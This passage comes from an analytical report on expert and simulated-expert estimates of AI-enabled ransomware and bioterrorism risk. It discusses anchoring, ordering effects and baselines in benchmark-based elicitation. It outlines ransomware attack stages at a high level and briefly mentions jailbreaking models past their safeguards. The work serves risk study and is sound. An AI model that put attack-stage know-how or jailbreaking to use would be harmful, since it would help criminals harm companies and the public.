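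The experts' mean estimate fell slightly, from 36% for "Network Tools" to 35.4% for "Unbreakable", even though the first solve time for "Unbreakable" is about three times as long. Two experts lowered their estimates, one made no change, and the two in Group B raised theirs by 2 or 3 points. The drop shrinks to 0.2 points if the mean for "Network Tools" includes the two experts who stopped there. The lack of an increase, despite a much longer first solve time, counts against a strong upward bias.

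The written reasons show that Experts 1 and 4 were responding, at least in part, to what the puzzle involved. Expert 1 considered it tedious rather than creative, noted the extensive existing literature on this kind of trick, and thought that a model at the level of the previous task could be more useful to the gang. Expert 4 worried that the first solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty.

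A weaker bias could still have affected the estimates. If the rising order added a few points at every step, the mean for "Unbreakable" would have fallen further without it. Both Group B experts raised their estimates by between 1.5 and 5 points at every step, as would be expected from such a bias. Expert 5 wrote that "Unbreakable" didn't seem much harder than the previous task, but still raised the estimate from 27% to 30%. However, the expert explained that the solution required deep knowledge of Python and might indicate deep knowledge of other things.

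Some increase in the estimates is also built into the question. A model whose hardest solvable task is "Unbreakable" should be able to solve the easier tasks too, so it can't be less useful than a model whose hardest solvable task is "Network Tools". If Experts 1 and 3 accepted that order of difficulty, they contradicted themselves by lowering their estimates. But if they doubted that "Unbreakable" was harder, a lower estimate would make sense, because a model that could solve "Unbreakable" and nothing harder might well fail at "Network Tools".

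The wording of the task descriptions may explain the dip more simply. The description of "Unbreakable" listed basic bypass techniques among the skills required, while the one for "Frog WAF" called for advanced techniques. The experts had only a few minutes per task and may have judged its difficulty by these words.

Language models responded differently to the same material. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the pilot with panels of five simulated experts, who saw the tasks in the original order with their earlier answers still in view. For "Unbreakable", these panels gave 51–61%, while the two human groups gave 30–39%, the largest gap on any task. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that an inflated first solve time may explain the gap. If so, the models relied on a figure that the human experts were right to distrust. But nobody knows the right answer for this task, so the humans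 may have dismissed the solve time too readily.

### How good is first solve time?

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), who developed the benchmark, call first solve time a strong indicator of difficulty. In *Cybench*, they tested eight models and found that at least one attempt succeeded on 73% of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes. Without step-by-step guidance, no model solved a task with a longer first solve time. Murray and colleagues rely on that claim about difficulty when they place their five tasks on a scale.

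The finding is limited evidence about the pilot because four of the pilot's five tasks lie above 11 minutes, where every model failed without guidance. The results show that these four are harder for models than the very easy tasks, but not whether the four are in the right order.

The first solve times are also rough. Seventeen of Cybench's 40 tasks come from a competition run by the company HackTheBox, which didn't publish these times. Zhang and colleagues looked up eight teams that had solved every puzzle and, for each puzzle, took the shortest time from the start of the competition to a solution. If all eight teams worked on other puzzles first, the figure includes time spent on those. A team outside the eight may also have solved the puzzle sooner. Both errors make a puzzle look harder than it is, which is what the experts suspected of "Unbreakable".

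For a puzzle from another competition, the only record was an announcement 4 hours and 52 minutes after the start. The organisers had released a second batch of puzzles at the four-hour mark. Zhang and colleagues assumed that this puzzle, labelled "easy", was in that batch, and recorded a time of 52 minutes. If they were wrong, the true time could be several times as long.

Even a perfectly measured time would only show how long a task takes people. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which gives Cybench results for several models, notes that difficulty labels based on human speed don't always reflect how AI models perform. Experts on Murray and colleagues' panel similarly said that a task can take people a long time because it is tedious or depends on some small piece of specialised knowledge. A model may be tireless and happen to have that knowledge, so solving the task wouldn't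 prove much about its general ability.

How far a model gets also depends on the help it receives. In the Cybench tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. With three attempts, a more interactive terminal and a series of guiding questions, it solved one with a first solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes. An expert elicitation could present either result as the hardest task the model can solve, and experts would get a very different idea of the model's ability depending on which one they saw.

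These errors can affect later work. For the nine attack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues had to convert an AI model's overall Cybench score into the hardest task it could solve. They assumed that a model that solves 48% of the tasks solves the 48% with the shortest first solve times. If AI models don't solve tasks in that order, the experts will receive a description that fits no real model.

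### The baseline as a second anchor

The experts may have anchored on the 25% baseline they were all given, as well as on the benchmark tasks. Several answers stayed close to it. Both Group B experts who finished settled on 25.5% for "It Has Begun", and Expert 6 began with 25.1% for "Network Tools". Nobody can judge a gang's chances that precisely, so these experts had presumably started from 25% and added a little to show that the model would help only slightly.

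Starting from the 25% baseline can be reasonable. It was part of the scenario, so an expert who expects no help from the model should answer 25%. The baseline was also evidence about the gang's skills. Expert 4 reasoned that a group with a 25% chance of success probably already had the skills that "It Has Begun" tests, and that the model would mostly save it some time. The expert also thought that existing models were already better than this one, so any substantial uplift should have had visible effects in the real world. Both are good arguments for an answer of 28%.

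Anchoring on the baseline would make estimates too low, while showing the tasks in rising order would make them too high. Group B's revised estimates never went above 38%. The experts may have judged that puzzles are weak evidence, or they may have been reluctant to move far from the number they were given.

To test this, some experts could estimate the gang's chances both with and without the model, with no baseline supplied. If they reported a much larger uplift than the experts who started from 25%, the baseline would be a likely cause. Giving another panel a baseline of 40% would help less, because those experts ought to give higher answers anyway.

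### One discussion, 45 points

The largest change in the table came after a discussion between experts, with no change in the task's difficulty. Expert 6 first gave the gang a 75% chance with a model that could solve only "It Has Begun", the easiest of the five tasks. After five minutes of discussion with colleagues who had answered 25% and 25.5%, Expert 6 lowered the estimate to 30%. By comparison, the mean estimate of the five experts who finished rose by 31 points between the easiest task and the hardest.

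Expert 6 left no written reason. A misunderstanding seems likely, since the question mentioned only creating malware, while the scenario also required the gang to install it on the company's systems. Someone answering the literal question could reasonably have said 75%. The discussion may have cleared this up, and the expert's next initial estimate was 25.1%, which suggests a lasting change of mind. But Expert 6 could also have been conforming, having just learned that everyone else in the group was at about 25% and knowing what sort of answer to expect from them next time.

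Discussion also moved estimates upwards. Expert 3 began at 40% for "Just Another Pickle Jail" and revised to 55%, after the other two remaining members of Group A had given 55% and 60%. The table records no new reason for the 15-point increase, which may have come from a good argument that nobody wrote down.

### When a task is impressive but unclear

Expert 4, also commenting on "Just Another Pickle Jail", found the task "very impressive" despite not understanding every stage. The expert's estimate was 60%, up from 45% for the previous task.

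A hard task can be good evidence of general ability, even for someone who can't follow the solution. Expert 4 also argued specifically that a model capable of this kind of escape would be much better than the attacker the expert had in mind. But to judge whether the ability would transfer to the gang's work, an expert has to know which skills the solution used and whether the gang would need them. An expert who doesn't fully understand the task has to go by how hard it looks, so the estimate will tend to rise with any task that looks hard enough, whether or not it has much to do with malware.

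Other experts noticed that their own abilities affected what they found impressive. Expert 3 suspected that their 70% estimate for "Frog WAF" might be too high because they were bad at Java, the language the task uses. Expert 1 would have expected the same task to have a longer first solve time, and so might have overestimated its difficulty.

After the discussions, Expert 5 resolved to think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. The expert's estimate for "Frog WAF" was still the highest they had given for any task, although at 38% it was only about half of Group A's. The puzzle may have been more realistic, since firewalls of this kind are common in large companies, or the expert may have found it hard to ignore difficulty.

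### Comparisons the pilot lacked

All the experts saw the benchmark tasks, so we can't tell from the pilot what difference the tasks made to their estimates. In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader guesses that experts would do better if asked directly about the outcome of interest, especially if they knew more about the model than its benchmark results. A comparison group that received a general account of the model's abilities, without Cybench tasks, could have tested this. If that group's estimates had been just as high, the tasks would have made little difference.

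All the experts also saw the tasks in the same order. A random order would have separated the effect of a task's difficulty from that of its position. If "Frog WAF" had come first for half the panel and still received an average of about 58%, the upward bias could not have been important.

There was also no known success rate to check the answers against, so the pilot gives no reason to trust one group over the other. The simulated experts' answers don't settle the question either. On average, the panel that Lorenz and Fritz ran on GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of Group A, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. But a language model has learned from what people write about security puzzles, so the puzzles that impress people may also sway its estimates.

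## Do estimates improve when the scenario is divided into steps and experts have more time?

The experts in the Cybench pilot had a few minutes for each task and judged a single part of an attack. Later in 2025, Murray and colleagues asked another panel about a whole attack, divided into parts, and let its members work over weeks. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

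In the scenario, a criminal group of about ten people, with resources of around $1 million, attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copies the company's data and encrypts the originals. It then demands a ransom for the decryption keys and for keeping the stolen data private. The encrypting software, known as ransomware, comes from a larger criminal organisation that supplies many such groups.

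The study used the IDEA protocol again, but the experts made both rounds of estimates in their own time. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) led the online discussion between the rounds. The panel considered ten risk factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so a full round required 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate consisted of the protocol's usual four numbers, for a total of 200 numbers per round. This was far more work than the pilot's panel had, though the experts also had far more time.

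### Ten questions about one attack

Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers try to achieve at each stage. They set the baselines from industry statistics and had a cybersecurity expert review them. They chose one benchmark for each factor.

| Risk factor | Baseline without AI | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups making such attacks | 10 | BountyBench |
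| Attacks per group per year | 200 | BountyBench |
| Breaking in | 60% | BountyBench |
| Running malicious code | 50% | BountyBench |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | BountyBench |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | Cybench |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | Cybench |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | Cybench |
| Size of a ransom, if paid | $550,000 | Cybench |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | Cybench |

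Each probability assumes that the previous step has succeeded. Four more steps, such as sending the stolen data out of the network, already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Murray and colleagues left these at their baselines to reduce the work. Multiplying the probabilities for these four steps and the five technical steps in the table gives an overall success rate of 6.4%. The chance that the victim pays affects only the damage, not this rate. Even if the panel had thought that AI would make all five technical steps certain to succeed, the overall rate could not have exceeded about 59%.

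BountyBench uses real flaws in real software, so it was a natural choice for breaking in and running code. Murray and colleagues also used it for the number of groups and attacks, because they expected these to depend on how easy the early steps are. Cybench matched its factors less well. They chose it for spreading through the network because a few of its tasks involve several servers, though they considered neither benchmark ideal for that step. They chose it for extortion because it includes cryptography puzzles, and the quality of the encryption might matter in a ransom negotiation. They thought the size of the ransom probably had little to do with either benchmark.

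Some questions were still complicated after the attack was divided into steps. An intruder may have to move between machines several times, but the experts had to give one probability for all of these moves together. If a group needs three moves and each works 87% of the time, it completes all three about 66% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because a method that worked once will often work again. The experts had to do this calculation in their heads, and Murray and colleagues concede that this may have made the estimates worse.

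Another difficulty came up when the panel discussed running malicious code. Some experts thought that AI would mainly help weaker groups, which would raise the average success rate. Others pointed out that weaker groups may also carry out fewer attacks. Suppose eight weak groups succeed 40% of the time and two strong ones 90%, so the average group succeeds 50% of the time. If AI raises the weak groups' rate to 55%, the average for groups rises by 12 points. But if the two strong groups carry out four-fifths of all attacks, the average for attacks rises by only 3 points, from 80% to 83%. Two experts who agree about how much AI helps each group could therefore give estimates of the improvement that differ by 9 points, if one averages across groups and the other across attacks.

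### What the panel did with the extra time

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same. Murray and colleagues think this partly reflects real uncertainty, since nobody has yet observed what criminals would do with a model that can solve the hardest tasks. But they note that a probability can't exceed 100%. The success rate for encrypting data starts at 80%, so AI can raise it by a quarter at most, whereas it could multiply the number of groups by ten.

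The baselines for the quantities were also less certain. Murray and colleagues reached their estimate of ten groups by starting with an estimated 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware suppliers and assuming that about 200 of them were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of the groups that did so both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of that subset broke in through software flaws. Their plausible range runs from 1 group to 40. An expert who is asked how AI would change the estimate of ten has to decide how much to trust that estimate before considering any benchmark.

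For one factor, one expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline. If so, more time doesn't guarantee that people use all the information they have. But the expert may have read the baseline and thought it much too high.

Another expert gave the same answer for all five tasks on one factor. Someone who thinks that the benchmark has no bearing on the factor should answer this way. If nothing transfers from solving puzzles to negotiating a ransom, solving harder puzzles should not change the estimate.

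Getting the victim to pay was one of the probability steps that divided the panel most, and many experts found it hard to generalise from the benchmark to this step. One argument in the discussion was that earlier models learned mostly from large amounts of general text, so a model that was good at programming was usually good at negotiating too. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks such as programming problems, and this can produce a model that is excellent at technical work but no better at writing. If that is right, a Cybench result was better evidence about extortion for older models than for newer ones.

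Other experts thought AI could help the group find more damaging data to threaten the victim with, or write more persuasively in a foreign language. But some argued that company policy decides whether a victim pays, and that police forces have professional negotiators who are far better than any AI. None of these arguments depends on which Cybench task the model can solve. The extortion step comes closer than the others to an anchoring experiment, because the experts saw increasingly impressive results that were only weakly relevant. A steep rise in their estimates from the easiest task to the hardest could be a sign of anchoring, though it could also reflect a belief that technical and social abilities improve together.

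On other steps, the experts said more about the tasks themselves. They generally agreed that the easier BountyBench tasks would hardly help a group break in, while the later ones involved flaws that could themselves let an attacker in. Some thought that a task based on Gunicorn, a program for running web servers, might indicate more help with breaking in than a harder but less relevant task. These experts were judging transfer and not just difficulty, as some had done in the pilot.

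Estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because BountyBench is more relevant to the factors experts estimated from it or because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty. Another explanation may be that AI helps more with those factors, whatever evidence the experts see. If half the panel had estimated the chance of breaking in from Cybench tasks instead, the comparison would have shown how much the choice of benchmark mattered.

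Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when they were further from the group. The width of a range is therefore a poor guide to how much weight an answer deserves, though the experts who disagreed weren't necessarily wrong, because the whole group could be far from the truth.

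No one knows whether the extra time made the estimates more accurate, because there were no true values to compare them with and no second panel answered the same questions quickly. The pilot used a different scenario, different tasks and different experts, so comparing the two panels can't isolate the effect of time either.

### Seeing all the tasks at once

When Murray and colleagues combined the panel's answers into a total risk, the total rose with every harder task. They suggest that showing the experts all the task descriptions together may have contributed to this by pushing them towards steadily rising estimates. In the pilot, which revealed the tasks one by one, the average dipped slightly at "Unbreakable".

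A steady rise in the estimates can be reasonable. As in the pilot, a model that can solve a harder task should be at least as useful to the group, and seeing the tasks side by side may have helped the experts respect this rule. But the rule also allows identical answers, and this layout may have encouraged the experts to spread theirs out. Someone who sees five tasks arranged from easiest to hardest may feel that five different answers are expected, even if the fourth task reveals nothing that the third did not.

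Murray and colleagues suspected that the presentation had affected the experts' estimates, partly because language models responded differently from the experts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. For each question, the model received a description of its expert, the baseline and the hardest task that the hypothetical attacker's AI could solve. It had to break that task into steps, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what its ranges implied and give a final answer.

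The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences accumulated in the total, and the human panel's estimated increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more closely than the humans did.

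Their answers also rose less regularly. For some factors, they expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, which breaks the rule that a more capable model can't be less useful. For running malicious code, for example, they put the most likely success rate at 61% with the models of late 2025 and 60% with a model that had saturated both benchmarks. They may have focused on how relevant each task was and forgotten that the more capable AI could also solve the easier, more relevant tasks. Murray and colleagues also suggest that the language model may have judged the difficulty of the tasks more accurately than they did in their own ranking.

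The two groups differed in too many other ways to conclude that people's estimates climb steadily, and language models' don't, because people see all the tasks at once while the models consider one at a time. The humans discussed and revised their answers, whereas the simulated experts answered once, because early trials had shown little benefit from a second round. The humans worked with five tasks per benchmark and the simulated experts with ten. All five simulated experts were the same language model, which may explain both their agreement and their caution.

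Some of that caution may have come from the instructions, which listed "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities" as a bias of the network defence specialist and described another character as "risk-averse". A language model told to play a conservative expert may give low estimates whatever the evidence supports.

A controlled test would change only how the tasks are presented. An organiser could randomly assign human experts to see either all five tasks together or one task each, then compare the average estimates for the same task. If experts who saw all five gave the hardest task a much higher estimate than those who saw it alone, the presentation would be the cause. The organiser could easily run both versions hundreds of times on a language model, but the results might not apply to people.

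A different problem appeared in the attack models for which Murray and colleagues had only simulated estimates. In two of the nine models, estimated total risk fell below the baseline when attackers used the AI of late 2025. One reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baselines. Some baselines had a long upper tail, in which a small chance of very large losses raised the average. The narrower ranges removed this tail and lowered the average, even when the simulated experts expected little change in a typical attack. Comparing risk with and without AI therefore requires checking whether the best guesses have changed or only the ranges around them.

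### How small biases multiply

Dividing an attack into steps creates more opportunities for error, because the estimates multiply. If an attack has eight steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 1.7% of the time:

0.60⁸ ≈ 0.017

If something about the benchmark leads experts to say 65% for each step, the result is 3.2%:

0.65⁸ ≈ 0.032

An error of 5 points per step, which few people would notice in any single answer, has almost doubled the estimate.

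The effect is smaller but still considerable in the ransomware scenario. Adding 5 percentage points to each of the five technical steps in the table raises the overall success rate from 6.4% to 9.3%, which would increase the estimated annual damage from about $102 million to about $149 million. If the experts also overestimated the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack by 10% each, the estimate would reach nearly $200 million, almost twice what it should be, even though no single answer was far off.

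Errors matter much less if some estimates are too high and others too low. With four of the eight steps at 65% and four at 55%, the overall success rate is 1.6%, very close to the correct 1.7%. Dividing a scenario into steps can therefore improve an estimate if experts make unrelated mistakes. Benchmark results can prevent this improvement by causing the same mistake in several estimates. In the ransomware study, the same five BountyBench tasks were the evidence for five factors. An expert who was too impressed by one of those tasks could have overestimated the number of groups, the number of attacks and three of the technical steps.

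In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues discuss a related difficulty with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. To be highly confident in the conclusion, a person must be extremely confident in every supporting claim. With eight independent claims, each 95% certain, the chance that all are true is only 66%. Murray and colleagues accept that this partly applies to their own method, but believe they can still reach confident conclusions by carrying each expert's stated uncertainty through a simulation. The simulation accounts only for uncertainty that the experts recognize and report, so it won't correct a bias that nobody on the panel has noticed.

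The baseline can also introduce a shared error. Murray and colleagues warn that the experts who reviewed their baseline models may have anchored on the figures they were checking, and the panel then started from the reviewed figures. If the first draft put the success rate for breaking in at 60% when it should have been 40%, a reviewer might have moved it only slightly, and nine experts would have started from almost the same mistake.

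### Steps or the total?

An organiser could avoid the multiplication by describing the AI model to the experts and asking directly how much damage such attacks would cause in a year.

An expert who answers that question can account for how the factors affect each other. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, more groups will probably take it up. Companies that lose more money will spend more on security, and the easiest victims may already have been attacked. Murray and colleagues admit they did not model how defenders would respond. Their panel could not correct for this because none of the ten questions covered it.

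Agreement on the steps can also hide disagreement about the total. Suppose nine experts give similar answers to all ten questions, but would differ by a factor of ten if asked directly about annual damage. They must disagree about how the steps fit together or about something the steps leave out. The organiser's calculation would turn their answers into a fairly narrow range, and readers wouldn't know that most of the panel didn't accept the calculation.

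However, a direct question leaves each expert to imagine the attack. One who answers $50 million and another who answers $500 million may be thinking of different criminals, victims or years. Experts misread even the narrow question in the pilot, and a broad one gives them more room to do so. Some variety may be useful, since nobody knows which version of the future is right, but then the organiser should ask the experts which version they had in mind. Separate questions at least show where people disagree. Murray and colleagues learned from them that their panel was especially divided about extortion, and a company can use them to help decide which part of its defences to improve.

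Dividing the scenario into steps also affects anchoring. If experts answer ten questions instead of one, the benchmark can influence the total ten times instead of once, but each answer comes with a reason that others can examine. The benchmark's influence on a single answer is harder to find because the expert has combined everything in private.

Research on expert judgement gives some support to dividing up difficult questions, but it is decades old and did not involve estimates based on AI benchmarks. Murray and colleagues did not ask their panel for a direct estimate of the total, so their study can't show whether dividing the scenario into steps improved the estimates. A future study could randomly assign experts to estimate either the total or the separate steps. If the totals differed widely, either the way the steps were combined would need attention or the experts would have been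 answering different questions. It would also be useful to ask the same experts for both, provided that half gave the total first and half gave it last, because the first answer could anchor the second.

Either version would show which method was more accurate only if the experts predicted something observable, such as how often teams with an AI model complete a simulated attack on a practice network.

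### Which of the estimates apply now?

To apply the panel's answers to a real AI model, someone has to decide which of the five tasks best represents what that model can do. This was difficult for BountyBench, which has no first solve times. Murray and colleagues had a language model rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty in four ways, then combined the results into one list of 47 tasks.

In the best result the researchers had, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model solved five tasks, which were ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. Because the first 14 ranks add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, plus three tasks ranked much harder. The experts' answers therefore apply to a model with quite different abilities from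 the real one.

The next step also seems to contain a mistake. The panel had not considered the task at position 14, so Murray and colleagues used its answers for the nearest easier task it had considered, which they identify as a flaw in a program called LibreChat at position 13. But their list contains several LibreChat flaws, and their table of the tasks shown to the experts lists the one at position 16. If the table is right, under their rule they should have used the task at position 3, and the human panel's estimate for the AI of late 2025 is probably too high.

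For Cybench, the panel considered the tasks at positions 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38 in a list of 42. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 tasks, so Murray and colleagues used the experts' answers for position 11. They would have used the same answers for a model that solved 23 tasks, but switched to the answers for position 24 if it had solved one more.

Newer models score higher on Cybench. *CT0* reports that the best systems scored over 80% on 33 of the tasks, which means they solved at least 27. If we count the tasks outside the selection as failures, as Murray and colleagues did for Claude, these systems are at position 27, and the answers for position 24 apply. If they would solve the remaining tasks at the same rate, they are at position 34, and the answers for the second-hardest task apply. On either assumption, the estimates labelled "state of the art" in the ransomware study are out of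 date for the Cybench factors. The estimates for a saturated benchmark were about an imaginary model in 2025, but the best systems are now only one or two tasks away from that level on the panel's scale.

The BountyBench factors need a new measurement. Murray and colleagues suspected in 2025 that their figure was too low, because the public leaderboard did not include newer models. Updating only the Cybench factors would create an odd scenario in which the criminals break in with help from a much older model, then spread through the network with help from a 2026 model.

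## What changes when the benchmark result is hypothetical?

In biosecurity, too, a real model achieved one hypothetical result within a few months, although most of the people judging that result had not expected it until after 2030.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and the median expert said 0.3%. They then gave *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities that assume a stated event or result has occurred, for 13 scenarios about what language models could do. In the scenario where a model matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts' median rose to 1.5%. Several other capabilities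 produced increases of similar size, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark of questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Biosecurity researchers care about troubleshooting skill because laboratory work often fails for reasons that aren't in any published protocol, and people without training have trouble working out why.

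The sample may not represent the field. According to the forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the organisers invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and only 3% completed the survey. People who already worried about AI and pandemics were probably more willing to spend that long on it. That could have raised both the 0.3% and the 1.5%, so the ratio between them could be biased too.

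### A result that was nearly there

The respondents answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, without knowing that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was already running AI models on the test. By April, SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute had found that o3 could match a group of top-performing virologists. They thought a model had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

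The experts' outdated picture of AI affected more than their guesses about dates. The institute calls the 0.3% a baseline, but it isn't the risk without AI. It is an overall forecast for 2028, which should already allow for the chance that models will pass the test. If S stands for the test result, an expert's answers should satisfy

P(epidemic) = P(S) × P(epidemic | S) + P(not S) × P(epidemic | not S)

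The last term can't be negative, so someone who answers 0.3% overall and 1.5% given S can't believe that S has more than a 20% chance (0.3/1.5). The two medians may come from different people, but anyone who gave both answers must have thought S was unlikely. If that person had thought S was 90% likely, their forecast given S could have been at most about 1.1 times their overall forecast, rather than five times.

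There are good reasons to keep current benchmark scores from a panel. Experts who say in advance how a result would change their estimates can't decide afterwards that a test they had considered important was a poor one. They also can't anchor on a score they haven't seen. But the organiser then has to ask about a world that the experts find strange, and they may make assumptions about the rest of that world that nobody intended.

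### What an expert may read into the condition

Suppose an expert considers two possibilities. AI progress may be fast, with a probability of 10%, in which case the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 is 2.1%. Otherwise progress is slow and the chance is 0.1%. The overall forecast is then

0.10 × 2.1% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.3%

The expert thinks that a model would match the virologists by early 2026 in 84% of the fast cases but only 4% of the slow ones. Hearing that it has done so raises the probability of fast progress from 10% to 70%, and the forecast becomes

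0.70 × 2.1% + 0.30 × 0.1% = 1.5%

These invented inputs reproduce the survey's medians exactly, even though in this example the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments doesn't contribute to epidemics. The risk depends only on the pace of progress, and the test result is evidence about that pace. The expert hasn't anchored or made any other mistake.

A colleague who has followed the tests more closely might agree about everything except how surprising the result would be. If the colleague expects a model to match the virologists in every fast case and 80% of the slow ones, the same condition raises their forecast only to 0.34%.

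Statisticians distinguish P(epidemic | S), the forecast after learning that S happened, from P(epidemic | do(S)), the forecast if someone made S happen and changed nothing else. In the example, the second figure is still 0.3%. Experts in the survey were asked for the first kind of forecast, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs something like the second.

A survey could separate the effect of the model itself from what its result implies about everything else by adding a question in which the model matches the virologists but its developer deletes it before anyone else can use it. Suppose an expert's forecast is 0.3% overall, 0.9% if the model matches the virologists and is deleted, and 1.5% if it matches them and remains available. The rise from 0.3% to 0.9% comes from what the expert infers from the result about everything else, including the models that competitors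 will soon build. The further rise to 1.5% comes from this particular model being available.

The date is another source of confusion. In one chart caption, the Forecasting Research Institute described the results as "achieved" in the first quarter of 2026. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's public post on the same study, uses a caption that describes the evaluation as "performed" in that quarter. Under that wording, a model could already have had the ability for some time. An expert who expected the result in the 2030s may also have imagined the world of the 2030s, with cheaper laboratory equipment and AI in wide use, and assumed those same conditions for 2028.

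A test result also doesn't show whether safeguards would stop the public version of a model from answering a dangerous question. The survey's forecasts suggest that safeguards matter a great deal. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% with protection against *jailbreaking* (prompting a model past its safeguards) and a legal duty on companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and customers. Two experts who agreed completely about the VCT could therefore give risk estimates that differ threefold because only one assumed these protections. The Cybench pilot avoided this problem by telling everyone to assume full access.

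### Scores and abilities

The 1.25% median assumes that half of non-experts can actually make the virus, whereas the 1.5% median assumes only that a model does well on questions about laboratory work. One would expect the first condition to be more alarming. The difference between the medians may be noise, but it is still odd that a test result raised the forecast as much as the real ability did.

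This result has reasonable explanations. A model that matches a top team might also help trained biologists, who were not part of the other condition, and it might be a sign of faster progress. People are also poor at distinguishing between very small probabilities. But the result would look much the same if respondents had been impressed by the comparison with top virologists and had thought little about what the test measured.

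Two reports from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, use conditions that are closer to the real task. The first, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), considers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Its main condition is a randomised trial in which the share of STEM bachelor's graduates who can produce an influenza virus in a laboratory is 10 percentage points higher with AI, say 11% instead of 1%. In a second trial, AI must also help such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges considers satisfactory. If both conditions are met, Righetti estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

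Righetti calculates the risk by multiplying the number of people in each educational group by the share who could make a virus, the share who would overcome the practical obstacles, the share who would try, and the chance that an attack sets off an epidemic. The inputs are published, so we can see how much of the increase comes from the stated condition. His rounded central values give a starting risk of about 0.16%. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 11%, gives about 0.47%. He reaches roughly 1% by also assuming that the same AI doubles the success rate of people with doctorates in laboratory biology, raises the rate tenfold for people in neither group, and makes attempts more common among everyone without such a doctorate.

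So about two-thirds of the increase depends on assumptions about things the trial would not have measured. These assumptions may well be right, since an AI that helps graduates that much would probably help others too. The survey's respondents had to make the same kind of inference from the VCT, but Righetti wrote his assumptions down, so a critic can remove them one at a time.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates went from 0.1% to 0.6%. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own. He acknowledges that this design gave reviewers more information but risked anchoring them. The institute's respondents had not seen his numbers, but he used their survey as one of his sources, so the two studies are not independent either.

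The second GovAI report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, concerns malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as NotPetya did. Its condition is that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop "elite exploits", which take control of widely used software remotely without action by the user. In a small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters assumed that this capability was widely available, whereas the VCT condition did not specify access. Their median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

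None of these conditions removes the need to judge transfer. They change who has to do it, and when:

| Condition | What the forecasters must judge | What someone must judge before applying the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A test result (the VCT) | Whether good answers become real help in a laboratory, and how that help changes the risk | Whether a model has reached the result |
| A trial result (Righetti) | Whether help in a trial carries over to real attackers, and how it changes the risk | Whether a model would produce that result in a trial |
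| An ability (the worm report) | How the ability changes the risk | Whether any model gives attackers that ability |

Biologists and security experts are better placed to answer the questions lower in the middle column, because they know their own field and may know little about AI models. But the last column also gets harder further down. Anyone can look up whether a model has matched the virologists, but not whether a quarter of moderately skilled attackers could now write an elite exploit. A developer with a deadline would probably use a benchmark to decide that. Company staff would then still be making the transfer judgement, and they might not record their reasons. An ability condition is still the better choice if the organiser also asks people who know the models, as a separate question, how likely the ability is given the benchmark result.

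### Did the risk become 1.5%?

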